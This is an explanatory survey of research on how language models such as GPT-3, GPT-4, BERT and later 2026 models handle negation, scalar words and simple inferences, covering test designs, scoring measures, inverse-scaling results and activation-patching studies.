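# How GPT-era language models handle negation, scalar adverbs and other simple inferences

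## How a language model's grasp of an inference is tested

A large language model is a computer program that uses the text so far to estimate which word is likely to come next. OpenAI opened GPT-3, a well-known example, to outside developers in 2020, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 followed. Since about 2019, linguists and computer scientists have been testing whether such programs get simple inferences right. For example, a man who owns no animals owns no dog, "implausible" is the opposite of "plausible", and somebody who often swims sometimes swims. People seldom get these wrong. In *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023) had three paid annotators judge each of 1,100 such items, and the majority answer was right 97.55% of the time.

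A model's errors on such items are harder to interpret than a person's. An error may reflect a fault in the model or in how the tester worded the question and scored the reply, and many disputes in this field are about which it was.

### Next-word probabilities and instruction tuning

Given a context c, a model computes a score z for every entry in its vocabulary (the entries, or tokens, are words and pieces of words). It then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

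P(w | c) = exp(z_w) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

where v runs over the whole vocabulary. To write text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and starts again. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the context of the tokens before it. Researchers with a background in psychology often report surprisal instead, which is −log₂ P(w | c). A word with probability 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits and a word with probability 1/16 has 4, so a higher figure marks a less expected word.

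A base model has been trained only to predict words, so it continues whatever text it receives and may follow a question with another question. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes how the company addressed this. Hired labelers wrote demonstrations of good responses and ranked several of the model's outputs. OpenAI then trained a second model to predict the rankings, and used its predictions as a reward while adjusting GPT-3 with a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO. OpenAI named the resulting instruction-tuned models InstructGPT.

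The extra training used less than 2% as much computing and data as the original training, and OpenAI suggested that it mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. If that is right, a base model can fail a test of inference simply because it does not treat the prompt as a question. Ye, Chen and colleagues found a similar effect in davinci, the base GPT-3 model, in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023). When they removed the closing cue "Answer" from their prompts, the share of usable replies fell steeply on most of their datasets.

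### The GPT-3-era versions

| Model | Built on | Further training | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | (original GPT-3) | none | base |
| text-davinci-001 | davinci | human demonstrations and top-rated outputs | instruction-tuned |
| code-davinci-002 | GPT-3 line, exact link undisclosed | none beyond prediction of text and code | base |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | same method as text-davinci-001 | instruction-tuned |
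| text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-002 | reinforcement learning (PPO) | instruction-tuned |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | text-davinci-003 | optimisation for chat | instruction-tuned |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | tuning for chat | instruction-tuned |

The details for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 come from Ye and colleagues, who took them from an index for researchers that OpenAI has since removed. Four digits at the end of a gpt-3.5-turbo or GPT-4 model name give the month and day of the snapshot, so gpt-4-0613 is the June 13 snapshot of GPT-4.

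*Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023), a study of negation, used text-davinci-001 as "base GPT-3" and compared it with text-davinci-003 as the instruction-tuned variant. But OpenAI does not class text-davinci-001 as a base model. *Deprecations*, the company's list of retired models, puts text-davinci-001, -002 and -003 under "InstructGPT models", and davinci and code-davinci-002 under "Base GPT models". OpenAI kept this division when it chose replacements. In *GPT-4 API general availability*, an announcement of July 2023, it moved users of davinci to another base model and users of text-davinci-001 to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

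Truong and colleagues compare two instruction-tuned models. The models differ in both their tuning method and their base model, since text-davinci-003 descends from a model that OpenAI trained on code as well as prose. A gap between their scores therefore cannot measure what instruction tuning adds to a base model.

Readers can also confuse OpenAI's models in two smaller ways. OpenAI noted in 2022 that the InstructGPT models it served to customers were trained with a "slightly different" method from the published one, and according to Ye and colleagues, text-davinci-001 was trained without reinforcement learning. OpenAI describes *davinci-002* as a base model "not trained with instruction following", but only a prefix distinguishes its name from text-davinci-002, which is instruction-tuned.

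OpenAI shut down the three text-davinci models on 4 January 2024 and set 23 October 2026 as the last day for gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. By November 2026 it had removed both from its list of models awaiting shutdown. Outside researchers can therefore no longer repeat the old tests through the standard service, which makes the exact version, prompt and scoring method reported in each publication more important.

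### Entailment, implicature and monotonicity

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of labelling the relation between a premise, such as "The man does not own a dog", and a second sentence called the hypothesis.

- **Entailment:** the premise makes the hypothesis true. "The man does not own a poodle" follows, because no situation makes the premise true and this hypothesis false.
- **Contradiction:** the premise makes the hypothesis false, as with "The man owns a poodle".
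- **Neutral:** the premise settles neither. "The man does not own a mammal" is neutral, because he may or may not keep a cat.

The pair with "mammal" comes from MoNLI, a negation dataset that Truong and colleagues used. MoNLI combines the labels "contradiction" and "neutral" into one, "not entailment".

Strict entailment excludes much of what people infer from a sentence. "Some of the dogs barked" suggests that not all of them did, yet a speaker can add "in fact, all of them did" without self-contradiction. Linguists call such a suggestion an implicature. Under strict entailment the hypothesis "Not all of the dogs barked" is neutral, although many readers would infer it at once. A tester therefore has to decide beforehand whether the answer key will follow strict entailment or include implicatures.

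Monotonicity describes how replacing a term with a more general or more specific one affects whether a sentence stays true. "The man owns a dog" entails "The man owns a mammal". The sentence is upward monotone in that position because it stays true when the term becomes more general. Negation reverses the direction, so "The man does not own a mammal" entails "The man does not own a dog", but not the other way around. Other words, such as "all", also allow a more general term to be replaced with a more specific one. In an example from Basmov and colleagues, "All animals need water" entails "All dogs need water".

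### One item, four tests

A cloze test removes a word from a sentence, such as the last word of "The man does not own a dog". The tester then looks at the words the model ranks highest for the gap. Almost any noun will do here (car, boat, piano), so the tester has to add context that rules a word out. After "The man's only pet is a cat. The man does not own a ...", "cat" is an error and "dog" is fine. Truong and colleagues therefore scored negated cloze items by their wrong answers. Each item came with a list of words that would make it false, and the score was the share of probability among the model's top guesses that fell on those words. A wrong completion missing from the list is not counted as an error, a weakness they acknowledge.

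The tester can also fix the candidate words in advance and compare their probabilities. In the example of the man with the cat, the tester measures the surprisal of "cat" and "dog" after "The man owns a" and again after "The man does not own a". The two contexts are a minimal pair, since they differ only in the negation. "Cat" should be less surprising than "dog" in the affirmative context and more surprising in the negated one. If "cat" is less surprising in both, the model is insensitive to negation on this item. The procedure needs no instructions and so suits base models, but the tester must be able to see the probabilities. In its July 2023 announcement, OpenAI still listed these among the features missing from its chat interface, so people testing gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 at the time had only the written answers.

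In NLI by prompt, the tester asks the model directly whether a conclusion follows. In the standard wording of Truong and colleagues, the item would read: "The man does not own a dog. Question ...". The correct reply is "Neither". Besides handling the negation, the model has to respond in the required format, treat "Neither" as the word for an open case, and apply the fact that dogs are mammals. A mistake at any of these points can produce the same wrong label.

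In open question answering, the model replies in its own words instead of choosing from a list of answers. A test might ask, "The man does not own a dog. Does he own a mammal?" The correct answer is that one cannot tell. This format is the closest to how people use a chatbot, but someone has to grade the replies. "Not necessarily" is easy to grade. "Probably not, though he might have a cat" gets the logic right but adds a guess about the man, so two graders could reasonably mark it differently.

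### Chance, prompts and answer bias

Chance level is the average score that random guessing would get, which is 50% with two equally common labels and about 33% with three. On a small test set, guessing can score several points above or below this by luck. On the 200 MoNLI items that Truong and colleagues used, it would score between about 43% and 57% in 95 runs out of 100.

A zero-shot prompt contains only the item, while a few-shot prompt puts some solved examples before it. Truong and colleagues used ten examples, drawn at random from the training data. Basmov and colleagues used only zero-shot prompts because they wanted to know what a model had learned from its ordinary training, and items of one kind are so regular in structure that a few examples would reveal the pattern. They also tried chain of thought, in which the model writes out reasoning steps before its final answer. For the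 dog item, the steps might be that dogs and cats are both mammals, so the man could have a cat, and the answer is therefore "neither". A correct answer of that kind shows that the model can work out the inference in writing, but not that it would apply the inference unprompted during another task.

Even with a fair prompt, one accuracy figure can mask very different behaviour. Suppose a test mixes four kinds of item in equal numbers, with "entailment" and "not entailment" as the labels:

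| Behaviour | owns dog → owns mammal | owns mammal → owns dog | no dog → no mammal | no mammal → no dog | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | entailment | not entailment | not entailment | entailment | |
| Always answers "no" | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Ignores "not" | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Two models can both score 50% overall for different reasons. One always answers "no", which is an answer bias and may involve no inference at all. The other handles inferences from "dog" to "mammal" perfectly but ignores "not", so it fails only on negation. The overall score also depends on the mix of items. If "no" were the right answer to seven items in ten, a model that always answered "no" would score 70%. Basmov and colleagues therefore grouped their items by correct label and reported each group separately. The two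 GPT-4 snapshots they tested leaned in opposite directions, with gpt-4-0613 doing better where the correct label was entailment and gpt-4-0314 doing better where it was neutral.

### What earlier tests had found in BERT

Much of the GPT-era work on negation aimed to recheck two results about BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. BERT fills in a masked word using the text on both sides of the gap, whereas GPT models work from left to right. In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) compared the probabilities BERT gave to "bird" and "tree" in sentences such as "A robin is a ..." and "A robin is not a ...". The 72 test items used nouns from a 1983 experiment on human readers. Both sizes of BERT gave the higher probability to the word that made the sentence true in 100% of the affirmative sentences but 0% of the negated ones, where the related word was still always more probable.

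That result is less damning because the 1983 experiment had found much the same in people, at least in an early brain response. This response, the N400, arises some 400 milliseconds into the processing of a word, and it also failed to adjust to "not". In addition, BERT learned from what people write, and hardly anybody writes that a robin is not a tree. Ettinger therefore added 16 items from a later experiment, half of them more natural, such as "Most smokers find that quitting is (not) very (difficult/easy)". The larger BERT always gave the true word the higher probability in the natural negated sentences, but never in the unnatural ones. Ettinger attributed the difference to how often each type of statement occurs in the training text, not to any grasp of negation. This is plausible, though 16 items cannot establish it.

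Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, used a far larger set of 42,867 negated sentences. They inserted "not" or a similar word into fill-in-the-blank statements of fact and compared the model's guesses before and after. The larger BERT ranked "fly" first for both "Birds can ..." and "Birds cannot ...". On their biggest group, 20,006 facts from Wikidata, its first guess stayed the same 45.0% of the time, and the rank correlation between the two lists of guesses averaged 0.848 (1 would mean an identical order).

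The 45% is much less extreme than Ettinger's result. In more than half of the cases the first guess did change, sometimes for the better: "Lexus is owned by" gave Toyota, and the negated version gave Ferrari. The argument relies more on the rank correlation, but a reviewer wondered whether any two similar sentences would correlate highly. To check, Kassner and Schütze compared statements of the same form with different correct answers, such as the birthplaces of Einstein and Newton. In all but two of their groups of facts, the lists of guesses for these statements correlated significantly less than the lists for a sentence and its negation, so adding "not" usually changed the guesses less than changing the subject did.

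They also trained a BERT from scratch on an artificial corpus with as many negative sentences as positive ones. It filled in the missing adjective correctly in 90% of the sentences it had trained on and in 20% of new ones. After further training to classify sentences as true or false, it scored 100% on new sentences. BERT could evidently learn the distinction with supervision, although the scores are not fully comparable, because choosing between "true" and "false" is easier than finding the right adjective.

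Reto Gubelmann and Siegfried Handschuh disputed the claim that such models ignore negation. In a 2022 study cited by Truong and colleagues, they used controlled minimal pairs and concluded that the models do respond to negation, and that earlier tests had underestimated them because of how those tests set the task in context. The models in the BERT experiments were also small by later standards. The larger BERT has 340 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, while GPT-3 has 175 billion.

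## Completing negated statements of fact

The BERT results do not show how larger GPT-type models treat "not". Truong and colleagues tested such models on six negation datasets to see whether "not" changes how they complete a statement of fact, and whether they can tell antonyms from synonyms and reason from a negated sentence. Most of the models came from two open families: GPT-neo, at four sizes from 125 million to 6 billion parameters (the largest is GPT-J-6B), and OPT, at five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion. Truong and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models they call GPT-3 and InstructGPT (text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-003) and FLAN-T5-XXL, an open instruction-tuned model with 11 billion parameters. They report factual-completion scores for all of these models except FLAN-T5-XXL.

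### The MKR-NQ test and its error score

The factual test is MKR-NQ, short for "masked knowledge retrieval on negated queries". Jang, Mtumbuka and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *Beyond Distributional Hypothesis*, had built its 3,360 items for BERT-type models. They took single-verb sentences that express facts from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and added "not" or "don't", or removed the negation if there was one. They avoided kinds of fact that can be true together with their negation, as with "Some adults are immature" and "Some adults are not immature". The lists of wrong words also come from ConceptNet. For "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of ...", the list is "NSAID", "painkiller", "drug" and "medicine".

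The error score is the weighted hit rate (WHR):

WHR_k = Σ c_i · 1(w_i ∈ W) / Σ c_i, with both sums running from i = 1 to k

Here w_i is the model's i-th guess, c_i is the probability it gives that guess, and W is the list of wrong words. The term 1(w_i ∈ W) equals 1 if the guess is on the list and 0 otherwise. The score ranges from 0, when none of the top k guesses is on the list, to 1, when all of them are.

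Suppose a model's top three guesses for the ibuprofen item are "drug" (0.20), "fruit" (0.05) and "toy" (0.05). Only "drug" is on the list, so the score is 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67. This score can be higher than the model's error rate because it leaves out the other 0.70 of the probability, which lies on words outside the top three. If all of those words make the sentence true, a word drawn at random from the model's probabilities would be wrong only one time in five.

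This situation is probably common, because almost any noun truthfully completes a negated sentence, so probability is spread over thousands of words and each gets little. An affirmative sentence has only a few good endings. Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024) point out in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* that this asymmetry puts a model at a disadvantage whenever only its top prediction is scored.

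### Larger models made more errors

On the plain negated sentences, GPT-J-6B had an error score of 0.083, GPT-3 0.172 and InstructGPT 0.195. Errors also rose with size within the GPT-neo family, whose smallest model did best and roughly matched a BERT of similar size. BERT's errors had also risen with size, from 0.078 for the base version to 0.105 for the large one over the top five guesses. Size does not explain the increase from GPT-3 to InstructGPT, because Truong and colleagues list both at 175 billion parameters.

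Truong and colleagues also tried three other prompts. The "contrasting" prompt put the un-negated sentence first: "An expectorant is a type of medicine. An expectorant isn't a type of ...". The "discourse" prompt joined the two sentences with "Therefore", and the "mask" prompt replaced "expectorant" with a placeholder in both sentences. Errors rose sharply with the contrasting prompt. Adding "Therefore" did not help and made the largest GPT-neo model worse. The mask prompt produced still more errors, especially in the first guess. A placeholder gives no information about the noun, so the models must have taken "medicine" from the preceding sentence. They conclude that the models were mostly repeating words from the prompt. This fault differs from recalling a familiar fact and ignoring the "not", although both produce the same wrong word.

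Because the list of wrong words is fixed, the false statement "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of analgesic" counts as a success, as does a completion that makes no sense.

A model can also score well on this list because it hasn't learned the relevant facts. A small model that hasn't learned what an expectorant is is unlikely to rank "medicine" highly, so it scores well whether or not it takes account of the "not". A larger model that has learned the fact can make the error. Truong and colleagues link the trend to larger models memorising more of their training text, which fits this reading. On this account, larger models have learned more facts but may disregard "not" to the same extent as smaller ones. A tester needs minimal pairs to separate the two effects.

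### Inverse scaling on instructions and questions

Researchers call it inverse scaling when larger models do worse than smaller ones on the same test. Jang, Ye and Seo (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, found it when they reversed the instructions for nine datasets, for example by changing "Complete the sentence with an appropriate ending" to "an inappropriate ending". They tested models on 300 items from each dataset under both instructions. Across four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, larger models generally did better on the original instructions and worse on the reversed ones. OPT showed the same trend.

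The average over both instructions stayed near 50%, as expected if the models ignore the reversal. Such a model, if it picks the sensible one of two endings 80% of the time, would score 80% on the original instruction and 20% on the reversed one. A larger model that picks the sensible ending 90% of the time would score only 10% on the reversed instruction. The inverse scaling then follows from larger models being better at the original task.

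Instruction tuning helped only a little. Further training on reversed instructions raised scores on those instructions but lowered scores on the original ones by about as much. Three 13-year-olds who answered samples from three of the datasets scored an average of 31.3 points higher than the best method.

Jang, Ye and Seo conjecture that words like "not" are so rare in training text that a large model treats them as grammatical mistakes and responds to the positive version of the prompt. This explanation fits their prompts only loosely, since none of the nine contains "not". Each reverses the instruction with a prefix, as in "incorrect" or "unnatural". Requests for a bad answer may be rare in training text however they are worded, which would give a similar result for a different reason.

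NeQA was one of eleven winners of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe in *Inverse Scaling*. Its makers used a program to insert "not" after "is" in multiple-choice questions, which gives items such as "A beagle is not a type of ...", with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. The wording is a little odd, but crowd workers agreed with the answer key on 98% of the items they checked. Small models scored near 50%. Beyond roughly 10²² training operations, GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and all the Anthropic models in the contest scored below that.

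McKenzie and colleagues attribute the fall to a "distractor task", an easier task that resembles the real one. A small model cannot handle the question format and guesses. A larger one can link "beagle" to "dog", but does so even when negation makes that answer wrong. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a case of the same error in MMLU, a collection of exam questions that was not built to test negation. On a question about where heat "doesn't flow from", small models gave high confidence to the option that would be right without "doesn't" and the lowest confidence to the correct one.

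In *Beyond Positive Scaling*, Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) extended the explanation by measuring its parts. They enlarged NeQA to 1,718 questions and ran their experiments on 100 of them, chosen from those whose original versions larger models answered better. This selection makes the trend easier to see and probably steeper than in an unselected sample. Guessing on 100 two-choice questions would usually score between 40% and 60%. With a zero-shot prompt, the base GPT-3 models scored 54%, 54%, 36% and 33%, from smallest to largest.

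For the instruction-tuned "text" series, which ends with text-davinci-003 (davinci-v3 here), the results in percent were:

| Task and prompt | babbage | curie | davinci | davinci-v2 | davinci-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions, zero-shot | 47 | 51 | 88 | 94 | 95 |
| Telling negated from original questions, zero-shot | 49 | 50 | 51 | 95 | 99 |
| Negated questions, zero-shot | 53 | 48 | 31 | 56 | 71 |
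| Negated questions, few-shot | 44 | 45 | 9 | 79 | 80 |
| Negated questions, few-shot with chain of thought | 45 | 47 | 89 | 98 | 98 |

The 9% score is the most informative result here, because a model that guessed would score about 50%. To get 91% of the questions wrong, the model has to know the answers and respond as if the questions were not negated. The same model scored 89% when the solved examples in its prompt included reasoning steps, so it could use the negation once it wrote out the steps.

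Zhang and colleagues combine the first two rows in a formula. Let t₁ be accuracy on the original questions and t₂ accuracy at telling negated questions from original ones. They turn t₂ into the probability s = (t₂ − 0.5) / 0.5 that a model treats a negated question differently. Accuracy on negated questions should then be

t = t₁ · s + (1 − t₁)(1 − s)

The score t is about 1 − t₁ when s is near 0, so it falls as knowledge improves. Once s is near 1, t is about t₁ and rises with knowledge. In the paper's data, t₁ climbs steadily, while t₂ stays near 50% and then jumps. The curve for negated questions therefore falls and then rises. A tester may see only part of this curve, depending on where the jump comes within the range of models.

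The formula gets the direction right but overestimates the scores. It predicts 85% for davinci-v2, which scored 56%, and 93% for davinci-v3, which scored 71%. Zhang and colleagues say they mean it to explain the shapes of the curves, not to predict exact scores. Still, the shortfall suggests that detecting "not" is easier than acting on it, since davinci-v2 could tell a negated question from the original 95% of the time but answered the negated ones little better than chance.

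### Curves that turn upward again

In the table, the upturn comes between davinci and davinci-v2, which differ in their training and in the base model beneath them. It therefore says little about size alone. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, offer a cleaner comparison, since they ran the contest's tasks on a single family, Google's PaLM. Its largest version has 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. Six of the eleven tasks became U-shaped, with scores that fell and then recovered as the models grew. NeQA was among them:

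| Prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 43.7% | 46.3% | 29.0% | 40.0% |
| One fixed solved example | 53.7% | 54.7% | 32.7% | 61.7% |
| The same example with reasoning steps | 53.7% | 52.7% | 69.3% | 89.0% |

Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models perform the distractor task and that the largest begin to ignore it. They call this explanation speculative and did not test it. Their label "U-shaped" can mislead, because the 540-billion-parameter model, given only the question, scored 11 points above the curve's low point but still did worse than a coin toss. Written reasoning helped the largest model far more than the increase in size did, adding 27 points.

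A small experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports the idea that models' handling of negation lags behind their factual knowledge partly because of how often negation appears in training. They trained several sizes of GPT-2 on film-review sentences followed by a verdict such as "This does suggest it is good", and included "not" in a chosen share of the verdicts. After one pass through the data, performance on negated verdicts fell with model size when the share was 0.01% (inverse scaling), fell and then rose at 0.1% (a U-shape), and rose steadily at 1%. Making more passes had a similar effect to raising the share. The setting is artificial, but the experiment directly varied how much negation the models saw, whereas Jang, Ye and Seo offered a conjecture. The results also suggest that the remedy may need less data than Jang, Ye and Seo feared.

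### Whether missing context explains the errors

Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022) argue in *Context Matters* that much of the early work misidentifies the cause of models' errors. "Birds cannot fly" is false in a biology lesson, but somebody looking at an ostrich might say it, and it could appear as an option in a multiple-choice exam. People assume the biology lesson without noticing. A model has only the words, so if it completes "Birds cannot ..." with "fly", it may have failed to guess the intended setting rather than failed to process "cannot".

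They therefore wrote items that carry their own context, such as "Jessica is a printer who doesn't like to draw. However, she does like to ...". Completing this with "draw" is wrong, whatever one knows about printers. To make the wrong completion as likely as possible, they chose verbs that the model itself ranked first for "Jessica is a printer and she likes to ...", and they included less likely verbs for comparison. They also wrote affirmative items, in which Jessica "tries to draw as often as possible" and repeating the verb is fine.

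Their best model was RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, which they had trained further on 315,000 Wikipedia sentences. It repeated the verb in about 52% of the affirmative items and 8% of the negated ones. When the second sentence was about somebody else ("Unlike him, Cleopatra does like to ..."), the RoBERTa models repeated the verb more than 85% of the time, so they were not just avoiding any verb that had followed a negation. The BERT models did less well. The further-trained BERT-large wrongly repeated the verb in almost 40% of negated items when that verb was its first choice, compared with about 2% when the verb ranked 50th or lower.

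Kletz and colleagues repeated part of this work and found that the affirmative and negated items differed in more than the negation. For example, "tries to draw as often as possible" became "doesn't like to draw", and words like "really" appeared only in some versions. Varying "really" and "does" separately changed the repetition rates a great deal. A model also often failed to repeat the verb even in the affirmative item, so its failure to repeat it after a negation could not be attributed to the negation.

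Their own test keeps only sentences where the model repeats the verb, as in "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to smoke". They make one change at a time and record how often the repetition disappears. It should disappear often when "not" is added to one sentence, but rarely when "not" is added to both or when "very" is added instead.

| Change | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
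|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" in the first sentence | 1.2% | 16.5% | 66.9% | 82.8% |
| "not" in the second sentence | 3.6% | 44.7% | 27.7% | 64.7% |
| "not" in both | 1.5% | 9.7% | 12.1% | 43.5% |
| "very" in the second sentence | 25.5% | 42.9% | 23.3% | 26.0% |

For BERT-large, adding "very" had nearly the same effect as adding "not", so the model may have been responding to any added word in the second sentence rather than to negation. Of the four models, only RoBERTa-large behaved roughly as it should when given better context, and even it repeated the forbidden verb in 17% to 35% of cases.

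Neither study included GPT models, but the argument can be checked against the GPT-era results. It is strongest against the plain MKR-NQ sentences, which have no context. It does not explain why the contrasting prompt increased errors. The first sentence of that prompt states that an expectorant is a medicine, which rules out "medicine" in the second sentence as firmly as Jessica's dislike rules out "draw". A defender could reply that people rarely write such pairs of sentences, whereas Gubelmann and Handschuh took care that their affirmative items sounded like normal discourse.

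Missing context probably inflates the error rates on open completions, but it cannot account for answers on NeQA that are reliably the reverse of the right ones. The only options are "dog" and "pigeon", and people easily found the intended reading. A model that could not work out the setting should score near 50%, not 9%. Solved examples, which at least show what kind of task it is, raised the score of the largest PaLM model but lowered the "text" davinci model's from 31% to 9%.

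### Evidence from newer models

Truong and colleagues noted in 2023 that ChatGPT did well on a small set of hard items from their benchmarks and warned that their main findings might not hold for newer models. Nobody seems to have published MKR-NQ results for models from 2025 or 2026, so the scores above cover only models from the GPT-3 period.

Related tests show that the problem persists. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites Elkins and Chun's audit of ethical decisions, in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, repeated their original correct answer in 37% to 71% of cases after the researchers added "not" or a similar word to the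 question. Some of those questions, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", have as little natural context as any item in MKR-NQ.

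## What happens inside a model when it reads "not"

When a model answers "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?", the "not" may have had no effect on its computation, or an effect too small to change the answer. The reply alone doesn't show which. Two studies from 2026 examined open models, whose internal numbers researchers can read and alter, and both found that "not" does have an effect. They give different explanations for why it so often fails to change the answer.

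### How often models repeat an answer

Yoon and colleagues drew their questions from six existing benchmarks. Two cover general facts (PopQA and RippleEdits), two require reasoning about invented people and places (PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds), and two contain questions about images (GQA and PTR). A program inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into each question. One negated version of "Who is the father-in-law of Vita Herrera?" was "Who is by no means the father-in-law of Vita Herrera?" GPT-5.6 Luna then checked the grammar and meaning of the negated questions, and 105,048 pairs passed.

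The evaluation uses three measures. Original accuracy is the share of ordinary questions that the model answers correctly. The answer change rate is the share of those correctly answered questions that get a different answer when negated. The category preservation rate is the share of changed answers that stay in the same category as the original, such as one city replaced by another.

| Model | Original accuracy | Answer change | Category preserved |
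|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 32.6% | 39.1% | 94.3% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 41.9% | 47.4% | 96.8% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 44.8% | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.2% | 52.9% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B (text only) | 39.3% | 28.9% | 87.2% |
| OLMo 3-7B (text only) | 32.4% | 46.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 48.0% | 95.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 60.3% | 95.3% |

At these rates, GPT-5.6 Luna would answer about 523 of 1,000 ordinary questions correctly. It would change 251 of those answers when the question is negated, and 240 of the new answers would be of the right kind. The change rate may overstate how well the model handles negation, because nobody checked whether the new answers were true. For example, changing "musician" to "actor" counts as a success even if the person is both.

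Within the Gemma family, larger models changed their answers more often when a question was negated, unlike the GPT-3-era models on MKR-NQ. The six open models were more likely to repeat an answer if they had originally given it a high probability, though the strength of this link varied between models. Models also had stock answers to negated questions, a preference Yoon and colleagues call "negation bias". For example, a model that answers "Paris" to almost every question of the form "What is not the capital of ...?" will be right about Spain but wrong about France. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, the change rate was lower when the stock answer was also the original answer.

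### Whether a repeated answer is a mistake

People rarely ask questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?", and a listener could reasonably take the "not" for a slip and reply "Madrid". The benchmark's quality check did not screen for this, because it was instructed to judge "grammaticality, not naturalness or pragmatic plausibility". Three members of the team checked 240 items against the same criteria, but they report no test in which people answered the questions, so the models' rate cannot be compared with a human one. The appendices print the prompts for the judging model but not the instructions given to the tested models. An instruction such as "take the question literally" might have changed the results considerably.

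The appendices also leave open whether the two commercial models could reason before answering. Doing so made a large difference to earlier models on NeQA. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 reasons unless the user turns this off. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* lists "medium" as the default reasoning effort and "none" as an option. If the team kept the defaults, both models repeated answers despite having the chance to reason, but if it turned reasoning off, the figures describe only their immediate answers. Neither model was its developer's strongest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* places Luna at roughly the level of the "nano" models in earlier GPT-5 families.

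One comparison counts against the idea that models simply treat "not" as a typing mistake. If they did, they should ignore it less often in RippleEdits, because unfinished statements such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not ..." give less reason to suspect a mistake than a strange question does. Yet all eight models changed fewer answers there than on PopQA's questions (31.1% against 58.1% for Gemma 3-12B). The two benchmarks contain different facts, so this is only suggestive. Separate rates for the four kinds of negation would be more useful, because hardly anybody types "by no means" by accident, but the published averages combine them.

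### Models that respond to "not" and still get it wrong

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, used prompts that are less open to this objection. For example, "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ..." narrows down a large category, which is an ordinary thing to do. They tested six base models of about 7 billion parameters on 162 questions, each in four wordings. Every negated prompt had an affirmative partner with "indeed" instead of "not", and each pair had two fixed answers, "frog" and "dog" in this example.

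Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model scores the right answer above the wrong one. Sensitivity is the share of prompt pairs in which "dog" gains on "frog" when "not" replaces "indeed". If "frog" leads by 6 points in the affirmative prompt and by 1 in the negated prompt, the model is sensitive to the negation but still gets the negated prompt wrong.

| Base model | Affirmative accuracy | Negated accuracy | Sensitivity | Negated accuracy without late attention |
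|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

The sensitivity scores show that the models aren't guessing on negated prompts, even though their accuracy is near 50%. But sensitivity is an easy test to pass, because any gain counts, however small, and "indeed" may itself have raised the score of "frog". Negated prompts also have many right answers besides the fixed one. When Zhou and colleagues averaged the scores of several right and several wrong answers, negated accuracy rose by 4 to 8 points but stayed more than 20 points below affirmative accuracy, so neither an odd question nor an unlucky choice of answer explains most of the gap.

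### Activation patching

A language model processes a prompt through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1-8B has 32. At each layer, the model holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token of the prompt. Components called attention heads carry information between token positions, and groups of neurons called MLPs then transform the numbers at each position separately. The model computes its next word from the numbers at the last position.

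Activation patching tests what one of these components contributes by replacing its activation with one from a different prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two landmarks. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing one activation with the corresponding saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The researcher repeats this for every component of interest. To study negation, the researcher can use the same question with and without "not" as the two prompts.

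Yoon and colleagues measure the result with the gap g between two log probabilities, that of the model's alternative answer ("Paris") minus that of its original answer ("Madrid"):

shift = (g_negated − g_patched) / (g_negated − g_original)

Suppose g is 4 for the negated question and −6 for the original, a difference of 10. If a patch lowers g for the negated question to 2, the shift is 2/10, or 20%. A shift of 100% would mean the patch had undone the whole effect of "not" on the choice between the two answers.

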